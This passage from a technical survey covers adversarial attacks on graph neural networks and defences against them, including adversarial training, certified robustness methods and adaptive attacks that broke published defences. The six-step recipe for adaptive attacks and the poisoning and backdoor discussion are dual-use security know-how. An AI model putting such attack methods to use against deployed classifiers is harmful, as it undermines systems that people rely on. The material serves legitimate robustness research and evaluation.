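min over θ of [max over A′ of L(θ; A′, X)]

Here A′ can be any graph within the budget Δ of the original. Xu and colleagues applied this to GCNs in 2019, using their projected gradient attack for the inner part. Each training step first attacks the current model and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked graph. If the attack takes 20 gradient steps, one update takes about 21 times the usual computation. The method also prepares the model only for attacks no stronger than the one used in training.

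For several years, it was unclear whether adversarial training worked on graphs. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues explained part of the reason at NeurIPS in 2023. In an evasion test with transductive learning, the operator has already seen the clean graph, including the test nodes and their links. A model that memorised this graph and ignored the altered one would be perfectly robust in the test but would not help classify new nodes. Earlier experiments had also used the model's own predictions as extra training labels, which accounted for much of the improvement that seemed to come from adversarial training.

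The same setup can hide a real benefit of adversarial training, because there is less room for improvement if memorised links or extra labels have already raised the robustness score. Gosch and colleagues therefore kept the test nodes out of the training graph and added them only for evaluation.

They also found that the GCN itself was part of the problem. Its formula fixes how much a node's neighbours count relative to its own features, so training can do little to make it trust the neighbours less. In more flexible models, the network first computes scores H from each node's own features and then combines them as

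w₀H + w₁ÂH + w₂Â²H + …

where training also sets the weights w₀, w₁ and so on. Suppose a paper's own words give the correct class a lead of 0.6, but false links have turned the lead after one round of mixing into −0.2. A model that used only the mixed scores would be wrong. With w₀ and w₁ both at 0.5, the lead is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the paper keeps its class. Adversarial training made such models considerably more robust.

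A model that gives more weight to a node's own features, as GraphSAGE does, should be easier to fool by rewriting the node's text. If the attack used in training limits only the total number of changes to the graph, it can replace every link of a poorly connected paper, and a model that trains on many such cases learns to ignore links altogether. Gosch and colleagues designed an attack that also limits the number of changes at each node, which leaves the model some genuine links to learn from.

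### When linked nodes usually differ

Most of these defences rely on homophily. Jaccard-GCN deletes links between dissimilar nodes, Pro-GNN penalises them, and the robust averages ignore neighbours that differ from the rest. In a heterophilous graph, however, links between dissimilar nodes are normal. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GJDNet* that the harmful links in an attack on such a graph are those between similar nodes. A rule like Jaccard-GCN's would keep these links.

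Their defence, GJDNet, is a good example of how elaborate these models have become. It first converts each node's features into several shorter rows, three in the main tests, so that a false neighbour that is misleading in one respect need not affect the others. For each of these rows, it compares a node with all its neighbours by cosine similarity and removes the outliers:

1. Calculate the mean and the median of the similarities.
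2. Use the median as the reference value if the mean is lower than the median, which suggests a few unusually dissimilar neighbours. Otherwise use the mean.
3. Ignore any neighbour whose similarity is further than ε from the reference value.

If the similarities are 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and −0.5, the mean is 0.5 and the median is 0.7, so the reference value is 0.7. With ε = 0.8, GJDNet ignores the last neighbour, whose similarity is 1.2 below the reference value. The rule can also remove a neighbour that is unusually similar, so it doesn't depend on homophily. It still relies on most of the node's links being genuine.

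GJDNet also changes the final classification. Training pulls the labelled nodes of each class towards a common centre and pushes the centres apart. Each class then has a sphere around its centre that extends to its furthest labelled node. A new node gets the class of the nearest centre if it lies within that class's sphere, and the model rejects it if it lies outside every sphere. When an attack had changed 5% of the edges, GJDNet rejected between 46% and 78% of the affected test nodes, depending on the graph. An operator would also need to know how many unaffected nodes it rejected, which this measure does not include.

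The table gives accuracy in per cent on the clean graph and after Xu and colleagues' min-max attack changed 25% of the edges. Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin are small heterophilous graphs. SimPGCN is an earlier defence that adds a second graph linking nodes with similar features.

| Graph | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | SimPGCN | GJDNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.3 → 73.9 | 83.7 → 74.2 | 82.9 → 75.2 | 85.6 → 77.7 |
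| PubMed | 85.9 → 62.5 | 86.1 → 62.7 | 87.5 → 77.1 | 88.2 → 68.0 |
| Texas | 46.4 → 41.6 | 55.0 → 44.9 | 58.3 → 53.8 | 66.7 → 60.5 |
| Cornell | 34.2 → 30.1 | 43.5 → 34.9 | 46.9 → 42.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Wisconsin | 40.5 → 36.5 | 47.5 → 41.1 | 60.9 → 56.2 | 61.4 → 57.2 |

On the three heterophilous graphs, Jaccard-GCN was more accurate than the plain GCN on clean data, probably because many of the links it deleted had been misleading. But it lost more accuracy than the GCN under attack, about twice as much on Texas and Cornell, as expected if the rule keeps the false links. It hardly helped on Cora and PubMed, although it had beaten the GCN by 13 and 8 points on them in Jin and colleagues' tests with a different attack.

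GJDNet had the highest accuracy in every row except PubMed under attack, but much of its lead existed before the attack. On Texas it was 20 points ahead of the GCN on the clean graph and 19 points ahead after the attack, and on Cornell it lost twice as many points as the GCN did. It is a better classifier for these graphs, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker. Texas and Cornell also have only 183 nodes each, so a single node changes accuracy by at least half a point. Cui and colleagues did not include a network that ignores links, which would have been a useful comparison on graphs where links give so little information about a node's class.

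GJDNet switches off its filter for nodes with few links, and on Cora the best cut-off was seven links. A typical Cora paper has about four, so most papers never went through the filter. Even so, removing the filter lowered accuracy on Cora by two points when 5% of the edges had changed.

Cui and colleagues compared GJDNet with nine other models on eight graphs, with ten runs per result, which is more thorough than most of the early papers. They report that GJDNet takes longer to run than a GCN but much less time than the slowest defence they tested. They used the min-max attack, Nettack without feature changes, and random changes to edges. None of these attacks is adapted to GJDNet's filter, which an attacker could try to avoid by choosing false neighbours whose similarity to the target is close to the median.

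## 2019 to 2026: proofs that a prediction cannot be flipped

If an attack flips the predictions for 40% of a graph's nodes, at most 60% of the predictions are robust within that budget. This is only an upper bound, because a better attack might flip more. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change can flip a prediction, so certificates give a lower bound. If 30% of the nodes have certificates, at least 30% of the predictions are robust, whatever attacks are developed later. It is unknown whether the remaining 30% are robust.

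Certificates are attractive because many defences that had looked strong failed against attackers who knew about them. But each certificate holds only for one kind of model, one kind of change and one budget. It also proves only that a prediction stays the same, so a wrong prediction can be certified. Some papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified.

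### Changes to words

Zügner and Günnemann (2019) gave the first certificate for GCNs in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*. It covers evasion attacks on binary features. The attacker may flip up to q words in any one node within two links of the target, and up to Q words in total. In the experiments, q was 1% of the dictionary, or 5 words on PubMed and 37 on Citeseer.

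A prediction is safe if the target's margin stays positive after the worst permitted change. Zügner and Günnemann calculate a lower bound on this worst-case margin instead of searching for the change itself.

Nettack drops the ReLU, but a proof about the real GCN has to keep it. Zügner and Günnemann first work out the lowest value R and the highest value S that the permitted changes can give to each ReLU's input. If both are positive, the output equals the input, and if both are negative, the output is zero. If R is negative and S is positive, they let the output y for an input x take any value that satisfies

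y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ S(x − R)/(S − R)

For example, let R = −1 and S = 3. A real ReLU turns an input of 1 into 1, but the relaxed version allows any output from 1 to 1.5. The imaginary attacker may pick whichever value does the most damage, so a prediction that survives this attacker also survives any real one. All the conditions are now linear, so the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve reliably.

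The relaxation also lets the attacker insert fractions of words. Zügner and Günnemann prove that there is always a worst-case attack that uses only whole words, so only the ReLU step loses precision. With links, allowing fractions can make an attack look more damaging than any real one.

Solving a linear program for every node is slow, so they use its dual, a second problem in which any permitted solution gives a valid bound. Suppose four word changes could lower a margin by 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the attacker may make two of them. For any number ρ ≥ 0, the total damage is at most

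2ρ + Σ max(damage − ρ, 0)

With ρ = 0.4 this gives 0.9, the true worst case. With ρ = 0.5 it gives 1.0, and with ρ = 0 it gives 1.2. If the margin is 1.1, ρ = 0.5 is enough to prove that the prediction is safe. The only risk of a poor choice is failing to prove that a safe prediction is safe. The full dual has further numbers for the limit q and for the relaxed ReLUs. Zügner and Günnemann use standard values for the ReLU numbers instead of searching for the best ones, so a certificate takes about as much computation as running the GCN once per class. On Cora-ML, the standard values lowered the largest Q they could certify by only 0.5 on average.

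The calculation also identifies a specific set of word changes, and if these flip the real GCN's prediction, the node is not robust. With Q = 12 on Cora-ML, 54% of the nodes were certifiably robust and about a quarter certifiably not, which leaves about a fifth undecided. On Citeseer, 17% were certifiably robust and two thirds certifiably not. Nodes tended to be certified for more changes when most of their neighbours had the same predicted class. On Cora-ML, almost all nodes with a certificate for 50 or more changes had at least 80% of their two-link neighbourhood in one class.

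### Training on the worst-case margin

The lower bound on the margin is differentiable, so the operator can train the GCN to raise it. Zügner and Günnemann add a penalty

max(0, M − bound)

for each node and each wrong class. The penalty is zero once the worst-case margin reaches M, so the model gains nothing by becoming overconfident. They set M to 2.2 for labelled nodes, which corresponds to odds of 90 to 10 for the right class over a rival. For unlabelled nodes, they use the model's own predicted class and a smaller M of 0.4, since that prediction may be wrong.

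| Graph | Certified at Q = 12, standard training (%) | Certified at Q = 12, robust training (%) | Average largest Q, standard | Average largest Q, robust | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 17 | 76 | 6.8 | 18.5 | 67 → 68 |
| Cora-ML | 54 | 91 | 16.4 | 35.6 | 83 → 83 |
| PubMed | 15 | 63 | 5.8 | 47.6 | 86 → 86 |

These are large gains with almost no loss of accuracy. Including the unlabelled nodes in the penalty helped considerably, as training with labelled nodes alone certified only 54% of nodes on Citeseer and 74% on Cora-ML. The protection is uneven, however. On PubMed the average node withstood 47.6 changes, yet 37% of nodes had no certificate for 12 changes. Zügner and Günnemann write that an attack with up to 12 changes "cannot do any harm" to the trained Citeseer model, but this is an overstatement because 24% of its nodes lack a certificate.

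The certificate does not cover changes to links or poisoning. It counts flips of binary word features, so it does not apply to features from a text encoder. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) addresses the same problem with polyhedra abstract interpretation, a program verification technique that carries linear upper and lower bounds through each step of a calculation. The method's operations are also differentiable, so it can be used for robust training.

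### Changes to links in models based on PageRank

Proving that a prediction withstands changes to links is harder than proving it for changes to words, because a new link changes the weights in the sum as well as the values being added. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) made the problem manageable by using a different model. In this model, an ordinary neural network scores each node from its own features, and the scores are then mixed once using personalised PageRank. A walker starts at node v and, at each step, follows a random link with probability α or otherwise jumps back to v. The weight of node u in the prediction for v is the share of time the walker spends at u.

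Let h(v) be the lead that v's own features give to its class over one rival. The margin m(v) then satisfies

m(v) = (1 − α) h(v) + α × (the average of m(u) over the nodes u that v links to)

Suppose α is 0.85, v has a lead of 1 from its own features, and it links to two nodes with margins of 0.8 and 0.6. Its margin is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.7 ≈ 0.75. If the attacker may change one of v's links, deleting the link to the stronger neighbour lowers the margin to 0.66, and adding a link to a node with margin −1 lowers it to 0.26. If the margins of the other three nodes are already as low as the attacker can make them, the attacker cannot flip v's prediction to this rival class.

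The full method applies this reasoning to every node at once. The attacker has a local budget, a limit on the changes to each node's outgoing links:

1. Calculate all the margins.
2. At each node, choose the permitted changes that lower its margin most.
3. Recalculate the margins and repeat until the choices stop changing.

Lowering one node's margin never raises another's, so the same set of changes is the worst case for every target node. One run per pair of classes is therefore enough for the whole graph, and each run takes a few seconds on graphs with more than 10,000 nodes. The result is exact, so every node without a certificate can be successfully attacked.

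This method does not work when the total number of changes is limited, because changes at different nodes then count toward the same limit. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the exact problem becomes computationally hard, and calculate a lower bound on the margin instead. Because the true margin may be higher than this bound, a node without a certificate may still be safe.

Their budgets also need careful reading. The attacker could make up to d − 11 + s changes to the links of a node with d links, or none if this number was negative, where s set the strength of the attack. At s = 10 the attacker could change all but one of a node's links, but at s = 6 the attacker could not change any outgoing links of a node with five links or fewer, which describes most papers in a citation graph. The attacker also could not remove a set of links that kept the graph connected, about a third of the links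 in Cora-ML.

Within these limits, more nodes were certified when the attacker could only remove links than when the attacker could also add them. Training on the worst-case margin raised the certified share by around 13% in the removal-only case. Lowering α to give neighbours less weight was simpler. It increased robustness considerably and reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

The certificate also covers label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links without a neural network. It does not cover the standard GCN, which applies a ReLU between two rounds of mixing. In 2020, Zügner and Günnemann published a separate certificate for GCNs that covers changes to the graph's links.

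### Voting over random copies of the graph

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) uses randomised smoothing, a technique from research on images. The method makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, classifies the target node in each copy and takes the most common answer. A few changes by an attacker hardly alter the mix of copies, which limits how much those changes can shift the vote counts. The method does not require analysing the network itself, so it works for any graph neural network, and it covers changes to links, features or both.

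Earlier versions for binary data flipped every entry with the same probability, which adds too many random links to a sparse graph. On Cora-ML, a probability of 0.01 gives each paper about 28 random links, compared with about six real ones. A much smaller probability leaves the links intact but gives almost no guarantee. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use one probability, p₋, for deleting a link and another, p₊, for adding one. In one test on Cora-ML, p₋ was 0.4 and p₊ was 0.00002. A random copy then lost about 3,400 of the graph's 8,416 links and gained about 90.

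Suppose p₋ is 0.6, p₊ is close to zero, and the model predicts the target's usual class in 95% of the copies. If the attacker adds a link, random deletion removes it from 60% of the copies. Those copies look like copies of the clean graph, so the model predicts the usual class in 95% of them. Even if it predicts another class in all of the other 40%, the usual class keeps 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of the vote.

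If the attacker deletes a link instead, that link was already missing from 60% of the clean copies. In the worst case, every dissenting vote came from those copies, so the dissenting share rises from 5% to 0.05/0.6, or about 8%, and the usual class still gets 92% of the votes. After r changes, a class with an original share p is guaranteed a share of approximately p · p₋ʳ if the changes are additions, and 1 − (1 − p)/p₋ʳ if they are deletions.

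| Links changed | Guaranteed share if all are added (%) | Guaranteed share if all are deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 92 |
| 2 | 34 | 86 |
| 4 | 12 | 61 |
| 5 | 7 | 36 |

A prediction is certified as long as its guaranteed share stays above 50%, so this one can withstand one added link or four deleted ones. If the deletion probability p₋ is 0.4, the guaranteed share is at most 40% after a single addition, which is too low for a certificate. The operator therefore has to delete most links at random to certify a prediction against even one false link.

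The exact calculation also uses p₊. Only the entries the attacker changed matter, because the random noise is the same everywhere else. With r changes, the calculation has r + 1 cases, however large the graph is. An earlier method needed up to n⁴ cases for a graph with n nodes.

For a GCN with a single probability of 0.1, the average node had a certificate for about two added or two deleted words. Separate probabilities of p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.8 raised this to 4.9 added or 12.7 deleted words. Links were harder to certify than words, and judging by the table, added links were the hardest. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that "none of the graph models are really robust", especially to changes in links.

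They also tried setting p₊ to zero, so that random copies only lose links. This gave much better certificates for deletions. These certificates are also useful when an attacker has already added false links, because deleting those links restores the clean graph. A certificate that covers those deletions shows that the model would have given the same answer on the clean graph. This holds only for a model with fixed weights, so it gives no protection if the false links also affected training.

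The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to a single run of the underlying GCN. It is also statistical, because Bojchevski and colleagues estimated the vote from a million random copies, with the confidence level set at 99%.

### One budget for many predictions

Counting certificates node by node is too pessimistic when the attacker wants to damage the whole graph. It allows a different altered graph for each target, but a real attacker must choose one for all targets. In *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023, first presented in 2021), Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues calculated how many predictions are guaranteed to survive a single attack.

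Suppose ten papers have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, and an attacker may change 12 words in total. Each paper's prediction is certified against two word changes in its neighbourhood, but not three. Considered separately, none of the ten predictions is certified against this attacker, because all 12 changes could fall in its neighbourhood. But flipping each prediction takes at least three changes in its own neighbourhood, so the attacker can flip at most four, and at least six stay the same.

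Real neighbourhoods overlap, and one change may count against several nodes. Let b(m) be the number of words the attacker changes in node m, let ψₙ(m) be 1 if node m can influence node n and 0 otherwise, and let pₙ be the smallest number of changes for which n has no certificate. Schuchardt and colleagues look for the b that minimises

the number of nodes n for which Σ ψₙ(m) b(m) < pₙ

where the sum runs over all nodes m and the b(m) add up to no more than the total budget. They then relax this to a linear program, which may undercount the surviving nodes but never overcounts them. They can also limit how many nodes the attacker controls, even if the single-node certificates have no such limit.

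On Citeseer, this raised the average number of certifiable word changes from 7 to 351. The GCN itself was no more robust than before, since the improvement came entirely from a better calculation of what could be guaranteed. The result is also a count, so an operator who needs to know whether a particular account is safe still needs a certificate for that account.

The method depends on each prediction using only a small part of the graph. The calculation has to include every node that a permitted change could bring within reach of the target. If the attacker may add links anywhere, that includes every node in the graph, since any of them could become the target's neighbour. The method should therefore help most against attacks that change features or delete links.

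### Exact verification and its limits

A relaxed certificate can leave a robust node undecided. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, worked on an exact answer for networks with fixed weights whose layers combine each node's row with those of its neighbours. They express the network as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables may be only 0 or 1. These variables can represent links, and they can also make the ReLU exact. If z is 0 or 1 and the input x lies between R and S, the conditions

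y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Sz and y ≤ x − R(1 − z)

leave only the true output. With R = −1, S = 3 and x = 1, setting z to 0 would require y to be at least 1 and at most 0, so z has to be 1 and y is exactly 1.

The solver starts by letting z take fractional values, then tries z = 0 and z = 1 separately wherever the answer is still unclear. For a paper with four links and a network with 16 hidden units, there are 80 ReLUs and so up to about 10²⁴ combinations to try. The closer R and S are to the real range of the input, the more combinations the solver can rule out early. Hojny and colleagues tightened these bounds by using the graph's links and the attacker's budget, which let them solve more cases in less time.

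Graph size remains the main limit. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best exact certificates against evasion reach graphs the size of Citeseer, which has a few thousand nodes. Exactly verifying even a fixed network is NP-hard, so faster computers alone are unlikely to make these methods practical for graphs like ogbn-arxiv.

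### Poisoning and infinitely wide networks

None of these certificates covers poisoning attacks such as Metattack. A proof against poisoning has to cover every model that training could produce from any permitted version of the data.

Two related papers avoid this difficulty by studying networks with infinitely wide layers. As a network's layers grow wider, training behaves increasingly like a simpler method that compares data points using a fixed measure of similarity, called the neural tangent kernel. The prediction for a node then becomes a weighted sum of the training labels, with more weight on labelled nodes that are similar to it under the kernel. Finding the weights is a convex problem, unlike training a GCN. The conditions for its solution can replace the inner half of the bilevel problem, leaving a single mixed-integer program.

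*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to attackers who change node features. It also covered backdoor attacks, which combine poisoning with a change at test time that triggers the wrong prediction. Sabanayagam and colleagues extended the approach to attackers who flip training labels, and found that using the graph's links made models more robust to these flips.

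The label certificate is exact for an infinitely wide network but guarantees nothing for a GCN with 16 or 32 hidden units. Sabanayagam and colleagues report that it scales only to graphs the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer. The number of training labels is a tighter limit. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) give this limit as 100 to 200 labels in one part of *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the method as practical only for two classes and 20 to 40 labels. Cora-ML has seven classes, and a typical robustness experiment uses several hundred of its labels.

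### Splitting the training data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi proposed a simpler method for images in 2021. They split the training data into k parts, trained a separate model on each part and let the models vote. A poisoned image lies in only one part, so it can change only one vote, regardless of the network's architecture or training method.

Suppose 250 models vote on a node. The winning class gets 150 votes, its closest rival 70, and other classes the remaining 30. Changing a vote for the winner into a vote for the rival reduces the lead by two, the most any single change can. The lead is 80, so 40 such changes tie the two classes at 110 votes. The vote therefore tolerates 40 changes if ties go to the original winner and 39 if they go to the rival.

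In general, let n(c) be the number of votes for the winning class c. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so t(c′) is 1 if the rival c′ has a lower number than c, and 0 otherwise. The prediction cannot change as long as the number of poisoned items is at most

⌊(n(c) − max [n(c′) + t(c′)]) / 2⌋

where the maximum runs over all other classes and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The proof follows the same steps as the example. With r poisoned items, the winner loses at most r votes and any rival gains at most r, so the lead shrinks by at most 2r.

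Even a unanimous vote tolerates only about k/2 changes, so a strong guarantee needs many parts. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can be split into 1,000 parts of 50 images each, and the models trained on these parts together had a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flipped labels.

Gosch and colleagues extended the theorem to graphs, where data points are linked. The proof holds as long as the part an item is assigned to does not depend on any other item the attacker can change. They assign each label to a part by applying a hash function, a fixed rule that turns data into a number, to the node's features. They assign each link by hashing the features of both its nodes. An attacker who flips one label therefore can't move other labels into different parts.

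### Why plain splitting fails on Cora-ML

Gosch and colleagues used the labels of 843 Cora-ML papers, 30% of the total, for training. With 80 parts, each model gets about ten labels for seven classes and trains on only half of them, because the other half is used to decide when to stop. The vote was close to 40% accurate, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN trained on all 843 labels. With 100 parts, accuracy was just over 20%.

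Splitting the links causes a different problem. With 800 parts, each model gets only about ten of Cora-ML's links, so it is close to an ordinary neural network that ignores the graph. That network was 74.0% accurate on Cora-ML, and changing the links cannot affect it. A certificate against link changes is therefore worthwhile only if its certified accuracy exceeds that network's accuracy. PGNNCert, an earlier splitting method for graphs, failed to meet this standard in Gosch and colleagues' comparison. With more than about 30 parts, plain splitting was less accurate than the ordinary network even before any attack.

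### How ST-GPA fills the gaps

Their solution, Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation (ST-GPA), lets each model create extra training data from its own part. Against flipped labels, it works as follows:

1. Split the labels into k parts. Every model still sees all the links and features.
2. Within each part, spread the few known labels along the links. For each class, give the 50 nodes with the highest scores a pseudo-label, which is a guess that the model then treats as a real label.
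3. Train a graph network on the real labels and pseudo-labels, and add its 50 most confident predictions for each class.
4. Train the final model on everything in the part, then take the vote over all parts.

Step 2 repeatedly calculates S ← αÃS + (1 − α)Y, where S contains each node's score for each class, Ã is the normalised adjacency matrix, Y contains the known labels, and α is 0.9. It has no weights to train, so it works with only a few labels. Gosch and colleagues found that spreading labels first and training a network afterwards generally worked better than the reverse order.

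The proof holds even if many of the pseudo-labels are wrong. One poisoned label may corrupt hundreds of pseudo-labels, but only in its own part, so it changes at most one vote. With 80 parts, using pseudo-labels brought accuracy on Cora-ML back to around 80%.

To defend against changed links, ST-GPA divides the graph's links among its models and trains each model on all the training labels. Each model first predicts the class of every node from the features and its small share of the links. ST-GPA then adds synthetic links between the nodes that the model most confidently assigns to the same class, and trains a second network on the enlarged graph. The number of synthetic links can be up to 20 times the number of links in the original graph, which on Cora-ML would be about 160,000 synthetic links alongside ten genuine ones.

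Accuracy rises to around 76%, only two points above the network that ignores links. The guarantee holds, but largely because the models make very little use of the genuine graph. A single APPNP, a PageRank-based network that uses the links normally, reached 85.1% without a guarantee.

### What ST-GPA certifies

The certificate covers flipped training labels, added and deleted links, or a combination of both. Replacing one link with another counts as two changes. The certificate holds for any type of graph network, provided that training is deterministic, meaning that the same data always produces the same model. It does not cover changes to node features, because these determine which part each label and link goes into. Editing one paper's words could move its label and all its links into other parts at once.

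With 800 parts, the largest possible budget is about 400 link changes, and it applies only to nodes on which all the models agree. That is 5% of Cora-ML's links, as many as Metattack changed to lower a GCN's accuracy by about eight points. For labels, 80 parts allow at most 40 flips. Protecting links and labels at the same time is harder. On the small citation graphs, Gosch and colleagues could use only about ten parts and had hardly any certified accuracy against even one poisoned label or link. On PubMed, 200 parts worked.

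ST-GPA and the kernel certificate can be compared directly on a two-class version of Cora-ML with few labels. When the attacker could flip 5% of the labels, certified accuracy was 66.5% for ST-GPA and 68.7% for the kernel method. At 10%, it was 36.2% for ST-GPA and 32.6% for the kernel method. Neither method is clearly better at 5%, because the ST-GPA results varied by about 18 points between runs. Only ST-GPA can handle the full dataset.

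Gosch and colleagues also certified predictions against flipped labels on ogbn-arxiv, where training took 41 seconds per part. Links take longer because the method has to find many synthetic ones. Adding as many synthetic links as there were real ones took 68 seconds per part on the same dataset, or about 15 hours for 800 parts on one machine, and ST-GPA usually adds more than that. ST-GPA also relies on homophily, both when it spreads labels and when it links nodes of the same predicted class. On artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did.

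It is still unclear how far the certified figures lie below the vote's true robustness. Gosch and colleagues attacked a single GCN and applied the same link changes to an ensemble of 800 models, whose accuracy hardly fell. But the attack was not designed for the ensemble, and they know of no established way to design one for it. An attacker would have to account for how the links are split and then trace each change's effect through the training of hundreds of separate models.

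## 2022 to 2026: defences and attacks retested

Most published defences have no robustness certificate, so the evidence for them is only as strong as the attacks they withstood. Image researchers learned this in 2017 and 2018, when Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and Anish Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine defences they studied. By 2022, adaptive attacks were the standard test for image defences but still rare for graph defences.

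### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

Papers on graph attacks and defences used different datasets, splits and budgets, so their results were hard to compare. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, fixed these conditions for seven ordinary graph networks, twelve attacks and five defences, and set up public leaderboards. In the benchmark, the attacker acts after training and either changes edges or adds nodes. The test nodes are left out of the training graph because a defender who has already seen the genuine nodes can recognise the injected ones, a flaw in the 2020 KDD Cup.

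In Zheng and colleagues' evaluation, neither the attacker nor the defender knows the other's method. They accept that a defence can't rely on secrecy (Kerckhoffs's principle), and respond by running every attack against several defences. This favours attacks that work moderately well against all of them, and doesn't measure how well a defence withstands an attacker who studies it to find its weak point.

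### Seven defences against an attacker who knows them

In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues tested seven of the 49 defences in their survey: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC. They chose these before running any experiments, usually taking the most cited defence of each type. They left out adversarial training, partly because a poisoning attack on it would require an extremely large amount of computation.

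In these tests, the attacker knew the data, the model, its weights and the defence, but could change only edges. The tests covered evasion and poisoning attacks, both global and targeted, on Cora-ML and Citeseer. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Targeted attacks were run on 120 nodes per data split, each with 1 to 25 edges, and the budget went up to twice the target's degree.

Many defences did badly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each one to be as robust as possible against the new attacks without losing accuracy on the clean graph. They tuned the undefended GCN, which served as the baseline, in the same way.

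### How to build an adaptive attack

The method has six steps:

1. Find out how the defence works, for example whether it deletes edges before training or changes the averaging.
2. Try simple attacks first. The attacker can reuse a graph altered to fool a similar model or, for a single target, test every edge change near it and keep the most damaging one.
3. Follow the gradients of the defended model itself. For poisoning, follow them through the training process, as Metattack does.
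4. Repair the gradients if parts of the defence block or distort them. The attacker can replace or remove those parts during the search, but must restore the full defence for the final test.
5. Use a loss that doesn't waste the budget on nodes the model already misclassifies, such as the tanh margin.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as the size and number of its steps.

For step 3, Mujkanovic and colleagues also designed an attack, Meta-PGD. It combines Metattack's gradients with the projected gradient method, so it can revise its early choices. Meta-PGD was usually slightly stronger than Metattack.

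SVD-GCN shows why step 4 matters. In these tests, the defence rebuilds the adjacency matrix from its 50 largest singular components. An ordinary attack uses most of its budget on links that the rebuilding removes. Following the gradient through the decomposition doesn't help much either, because a tiny change to the graph can change that gradient completely.

The solution was to estimate how much of each change would survive. Let vₖ(i) be the entry for paper i in the k-th pattern, with each pattern scaled to length 1. Then

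Pᵢᵢ = Σ vₖ(i)²

where the sum runs over the 50 patterns. This number is close to 1 for a paper that dominates one of the patterns and close to 0 for a paper that hardly appears in any. A change to the edge between papers i and j gets the weight

Wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢᵢ + Pⱼⱼ) / 2

If δA contains the attacker's changes and R(A) is the rebuilt matrix, the attack replaces R(A + δA) with

R(A) + δA ∘ W

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. The first part is fixed, and the second has simple, stable gradients.

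The values Pᵢᵢ of all papers add up to 50. Cora-ML has 2,485 papers in the version used here, so the average value is 0.02. A false link between two average papers keeps about 2% of its strength. If one is a hub with a value of 0.8, the link keeps 41%. The attack on SVD-GCN therefore connects hubs, whereas Nettack tends to choose false neighbours with few links.

With 2% of Cora-ML's edges changed, SVD-GCN's accuracy was below 24%. In the main comparison on this graph, it fell to 24% in one of the four settings and 9% in another. For comparison, a network that ignored all links was 62% accurate on Cora in Jin and colleagues' tests. LowBlow, an attack designed by SVD-GCN's inventors, had done much less damage, even though it could use fractional edges, which the 2022 rules forbid.

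The first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days to develop, while the one on Jaccard-GCN took half an hour. The table lists the main adjustments for the other defences.

| Defence | How the attack changed |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Nettack considers only links that the filter would keep |
| RGCN | Follows the model's own gradients, with a larger constant in the poisoning attack to avoid dividing by tiny numbers |
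| Pro-GNN | Uses several models trained from different random starts, ignores the singular-value term, and starts from an attack on a GCN |
| GNNGuard | Increases a stabilising constant, and lets gradients through for links below the similarity threshold |
| GRAND | Uses one random copy per training step, repeats the same random choices, and starts from an attack on Pro-GNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Measures distances to all nodes instead of only neighbours, so that possible new links have a gradient |

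Pro-GNN was the hardest defence to attack. Attacks computed on one trained copy worked only against a model trained with the same random seed, which could be mistaken for robustness. Using a different trained copy at each attack step largely removed this dependence on the seed.

### How much robustness remained

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that adaptive attacks lowered robustness by 40% on average, which is not the same as a 40-point fall in accuracy. For global attacks, they measure robustness as the area between the curve of accuracy against the attacker's budget and the accuracy of a network that ignores links. They stop measuring where the two meet, because beyond that budget it would be better to discard the graph.

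Suppose the network without links is 63% accurate and a defended model starts at 83%. The defended model's accuracy falls in a straight line, reaching 63% when an old attack has changed 10% of the edges or a new attack has changed 6%. The area between the accuracy curve and the 63% line is 40% smaller under the new attack, but at a budget of 6% the two attacks differ by only 8 points of accuracy, 71% against 63%. For targeted attacks, the measure is the whole area under the curve.

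Almost half of the seven defences did worse than the undefended GCN against global attacks. Only GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept a noticeable advantage in some settings, but that advantage was smaller than their original papers reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML. SVD-GCN did far worse than the GCN, and the other four offered no clear protection.

The changed edges help to explain these failures. Attacks on Jaccard-GCN avoided links between papers with no words in common, but they joined papers from different classes as often as attacks on a plain GCN did. Sharing a word therefore seems to be weak evidence that two papers belong to the same class. Attacks on GNNGuard added false neighbours with very similar features and also deleted more genuine links. Attacks on SVD-GCN strongly changed the large singular values, which Entezari and colleagues had expected an unnoticeable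 attack to leave unchanged. Even some effective attacks on the plain GCN changed them.

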